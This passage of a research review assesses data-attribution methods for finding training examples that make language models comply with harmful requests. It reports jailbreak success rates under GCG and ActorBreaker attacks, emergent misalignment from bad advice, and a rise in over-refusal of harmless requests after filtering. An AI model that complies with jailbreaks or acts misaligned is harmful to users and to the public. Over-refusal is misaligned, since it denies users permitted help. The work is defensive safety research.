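Different models' scores ranked the examples differently. On automotive advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, well below the correlation between two seeds of one model. On career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. When Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo using other models' scores, most of the gaps between removing the top-scoring and bottom-scoring examples were smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family weren't consistently better than scores from models in a different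 one.

He et al. similarly found a weaker effect on other models. The 100 Alpaca examples they selected with Llama 2 gradients also made Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B less safe, but the effect was smaller than on Llama 2. On Llama 3, the attack success rate was 43.3% with the selected examples, compared with 25.9% with random ones. On Gemma, it was 48.8%, compared with 34.2%. Scores computed with one model can therefore be useful for filtering another model's data, but they are a poor basis for claims about which examples caused that model's behaviour.

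### Removing a fifth of a large training set

In the largest test so far, Reddy and colleagues used their Qwen 3 0.6B gradients to score Tulu 3, a public dataset of nearly a million fine-tuning examples. Their target was 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and safe answers to the same kinds of request. They grouped these answers into clusters, scored each training example against its nearest cluster, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, calling the remaining data *SafeTulu*.

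They computed the scores before training any of the models they tested, so the scores are a real forecast. They fine-tuned four larger models on the filtered data with three seeds each, then attacked them with GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the mean attack success rates.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
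|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the method of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe the reduction as "up to 22%". This is the relative reduction for Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7%. The relative reductions were 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for Olmo. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a relative reduction of 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing data at random lowered the rate by two points.

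Compared with random removal, SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 15.0, 9.7, 6.7 and 2.7 points on the four models. The standard error of the Olmo difference is about 2.6 points with three seeds per condition, which makes that result reasonably convincing but not precise.

GCG optimises its text against the model under attack, so a lower success rate could mean that the search worked less well rather than that the model became more likely to refuse. Reddy and colleagues also used ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful request gradually over several turns. SafeTulu again had the lowest success rate on all four models, but its rate was only 3 to 6 points lower than with random removal, and the standard errors were often 1 to 3 points.

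The filtering did little damage to general ability. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, models trained on SafeTulu scored within two points of those trained after random removal in 22 of 24 comparisons, and higher in the other two. The models may have become slightly too cautious. In a test of harmless requests, the small Llama model refused 67.1% after training on SafeTulu, compared with 61.6% after random removal. But it refused 70.9% after training on all of Tulu 3.

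Removing more data improved safety only up to a point. On the small Llama model, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 38.0% without removal to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3% as Reddy and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. They didn't test random removal of 40%, so it is unclear whether the filter had started to remove useful safety data or whether the smaller dataset was itself a problem. One can't predict the effect of a large removal by extending the trend from small ones.

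### Why did the filter remove refusals?

The gradient filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two collections in Tulu 3 that contain refusals of harmful requests. These rates are about twice the filter's overall rate. One of the removed examples printed in the paper is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. One would expect such examples to make a model safer, and Reddy and colleagues don't explain why the examples scored so highly.

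The choice of target is a likely reason. The target contains unsafe answers to harmful requests, with no safe answers subtracted. A refusal of a harmful request follows the same kind of prompt, so its inputs to each layer are similar to the target's. SimpleLoRIF scores each weight matrix by multiplying the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the output gradients. For example, a refusal with an input similarity of 0.8 and an output similarity of 0.1 scores 0.08, while a maths answer with 0.2 for both scores 0.04. The refusal scores higher even though its output gradient is less similar to the target's.

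Length may also have contributed. The removed WildJailbreak examples were 21% shorter than the ones the filter kept, and the kept refusal that Reddy and colleagues print as an example goes on to suggest a legal alternative. In WildGuardMix the difference was only 5%, so length is unlikely to be the main explanation there. Many of the removed examples in both collections may also not have been refusals, since the reported rates don't separate different kinds of answer.

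The language-model judge had a similar problem, removing 32.8% of WildJailbreak and 44.3% of WildGuardMix. It read the user's request together with the answer, and its scoring guide gave worse scores to texts that mention crime, violence or self-harm, so a refusal could score badly if it quoted a violent request or simply came after one.

SafeTulu reduced attack success despite these removals, perhaps because about 60% of both collections remained. A stricter filter would presumably remove more of both, which might help explain the result at 40%. One could test this by filtering only the data outside the two collections. Reddy and colleagues have released a tool for filtering chosen parts of Tulu 3, so most of the remaining work would be retraining.

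The method of He and colleagues subtracts the gradients of safe answers, which should reduce the problem because refusals closely resemble those answers. It still hardly improved on random removal for Olmo and the larger Llama model. But this method also differs from SimpleLoRIF in other ways, including how it represents the target and how much of each answer it uses, so the comparison doesn't show that subtracting safe answers is a mistake. Reddy and colleagues don't report how many refusals the method of He and colleagues removed.

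### Did gradients do better than judges and classifiers?

SafeTulu's advantage over the language-model judge is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. The judge's filter removed 15.4% to 15.7% of the examples in each of seven parts of Tulu 3, covering mathematics, coding, tables and science. Reddy and colleagues interpret the nearly constant rate across the maths collections as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content.

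Ties could explain it more simply. If nearly all these examples got a score of 0, random tie-breaking would remove about the same share of each collection. We can estimate how many examples the judge actually flagged. If a share $f$ of the whole dataset scored above 0 and tie-breaking removed 15.5% of the rest, a total of 20% requires

$$f + 0.155\,(1 - f) = 0.20$$

which gives $f \approx 0.05$. On this estimate, almost three-quarters of the judge's removals were random.

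The results from removing less data fit this explanation. With 5% of the data removed, the GCG success rate on the small Llama model was 36.3% for the judge and 35.0% for the gradient filter, with standard errors of more than 1.5 points. With 20% removed, the rates were 39.0% and 30.3%. So the gradient score wasn't clearly better for finding the worst 5%, but it was useful for choosing further examples to remove, where the coarse judge probably was not. A judge with a finer scale would be a stronger baseline.

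WildGuard's log-probabilities provide such a scale, and Paulo and colleagues tested them on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached 0.917. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment more, even though WildGuard's top fifth contained more bad advice. Identifying bad examples is a different task from identifying those with the largest effect. The difference in misalignment was small, though, and WildGuard needs no access to the model. Gradients had a clearer advantage when all the advice was bad.

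### Ranking preference pairs with activations

Activation scores are another alternative, and they take much less computation than gradients because they need only forward passes. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared the two on an undesirable behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The behaviour was almost absent before DPO training and appeared in 7.6% of answers afterwards.

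The training set contained 378,341 pairs of answers. For each pair, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the model's activations over the preferred answer and subtracted the average for the rejected one. They computed the same difference between harmful and safe answers to 150 target prompts, then averaged these differences to get a *probe*, a single direction that represents the behaviour. They ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the probe. They also ranked the pairs with an adapted version of LESS and with a language model that rated both answers for toxicity.

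The table gives the estimated cost of each ranking, excluding retraining, and the rate of harmful answers after retraining without the highest-ranked pairs.

| Ranking | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient (LESS) | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Activation probe | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity judge | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

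The gradient ranking did better than the probe at 3,000 pairs, about the same at 12,000 and much worse at 30,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples less similar to the target, while activations capture similarity in meaning, which remains reliable further down the ranking.

Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs, since the published confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. The three results for random removal give a rough idea of this variation. They range from 6.7% to 8.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Chance could easily explain the gap between the probe and the gradient ranking at 3,000 pairs, but it is less likely to explain the 2.9-point gap at 30,000.

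The order of the methods also depended on whether Xiao and Aranguri removed the selected pairs or swapped their labels. They tried swapping because many of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful answer marked as preferred and a refusal marked as rejected. With 12,000 swaps, the rate fell to 2.6% for the gradient ranking but only to 6.3% for the probe. With 30,000 swaps, the probe did best at 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for gradients and 3.7% for the judge. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate, to 5.0%, about half the reduction from the gradient ranking. Presumably random swaps weaken DPO's overall effect, including the part that teaches this behaviour.

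The judge may also have done well because the mislabelled pairs are easy to recognise by reading them, since one answer is harmful and the other is a refusal. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one model family, and gradients or activations might compare more favourably with the judge on a behaviour whose cause is less visible.

Kowal and colleagues report similar savings. Their gradient method uses a concept inside the model as its target. They also tested simpler scores based on probes, which they showed are first-order approximations to the gradient method. The simpler scores performed about as well as influence functions and were more than ten times faster. According to a summary on FAR.AI's page for co-author Louis Jaburi (2026), the speedup is over twenty times, but the approximations get worse under significant shifts in the data.

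Ranking by activations has also put examples in the wrong order. In the maths dataset that He and colleagues tested, retraining on the 100 problems with activations most similar to those of harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, while retraining on the 100 least similar gave 47.3%. Ranking by gradients put the more damaging problems first. For a large collection, it therefore makes sense to rank by activations first, then check that ranking by retraining on a sample before relying on it.

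### From ranking examples to judging a dataset

These experiments mostly test whether a score ranks examples correctly. A claim about a whole dataset depends on the mean score, and as with the LDS, a good ranking doesn't show that the mean is reliable.

In the bad-advice experiment, training on the career dataset raised misalignment from a very low rate to about 45%. When a fifth of the data was removed, the rate ranged from about 40% to 55%, depending on which fifth it was. Most of the effect was common to the whole dataset, so ranking the dataset's examples against each other can't detect it.

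Paulo and colleagues came closer to testing a claim about a dataset by using a mixture of good and bad advice. The good advice served as control data, and the model had trained on both kinds, so prior exposure can't explain why bad advice scored higher. Retraining on a random fifth of the data misaligned the model, but retraining on the lowest-scoring fifth, which was almost entirely good advice, did not. The higher-scoring kind of data was therefore also the kind that caused the behaviour here. However, the scores came from a model that was already misaligned, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have revealed the problem before training.

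He et al. report that, at the starting model, cosine similarity with the harmful gradient was 0.05 for Alpaca lists, 0.01 for maths problems and −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. Training on 100 examples from each group gave attack success rates of 39%, 41% and 13% respectively. The two groups with positive cosines raised the rate far more, but the random examples still raised it from zero, so a negative cosine didn't mean that training was safe. Three groups are too few to show how reliable the relationship is.

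Scores can also rank the sources of data. The preference pairs in OLMo 2's training set came from 20 language models. For each ranking method, Xiao and Aranguri found the four models whose preferred answers were most over-represented among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs, removed every pair involving those models, and retrained. The rate of harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 3.3% with the gradient ranking, 2.3% with the probe and 3.0% with the judge.

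The evidence for judging data by source may be weaker than it looks, because the methods chose quite different models. The probe and the judge chose four models each with no overlap, and the probe and the gradient ranking shared only one. Since all three removals more than halved the behaviour, removing the data from any four models might have a large effect. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a comparison with four random models, which would settle this.

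None of these four studies fixes a score for many datasets in advance, subtracts a matched control's score from each, and then tests whether the differences predict behaviour after training. The 32 datasets in the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark would be enough for a first attempt. With that many independent datasets, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.18, so only a strong relationship would be detectable. It would also be worth including a model with more than 14 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in the retraining experiments above.
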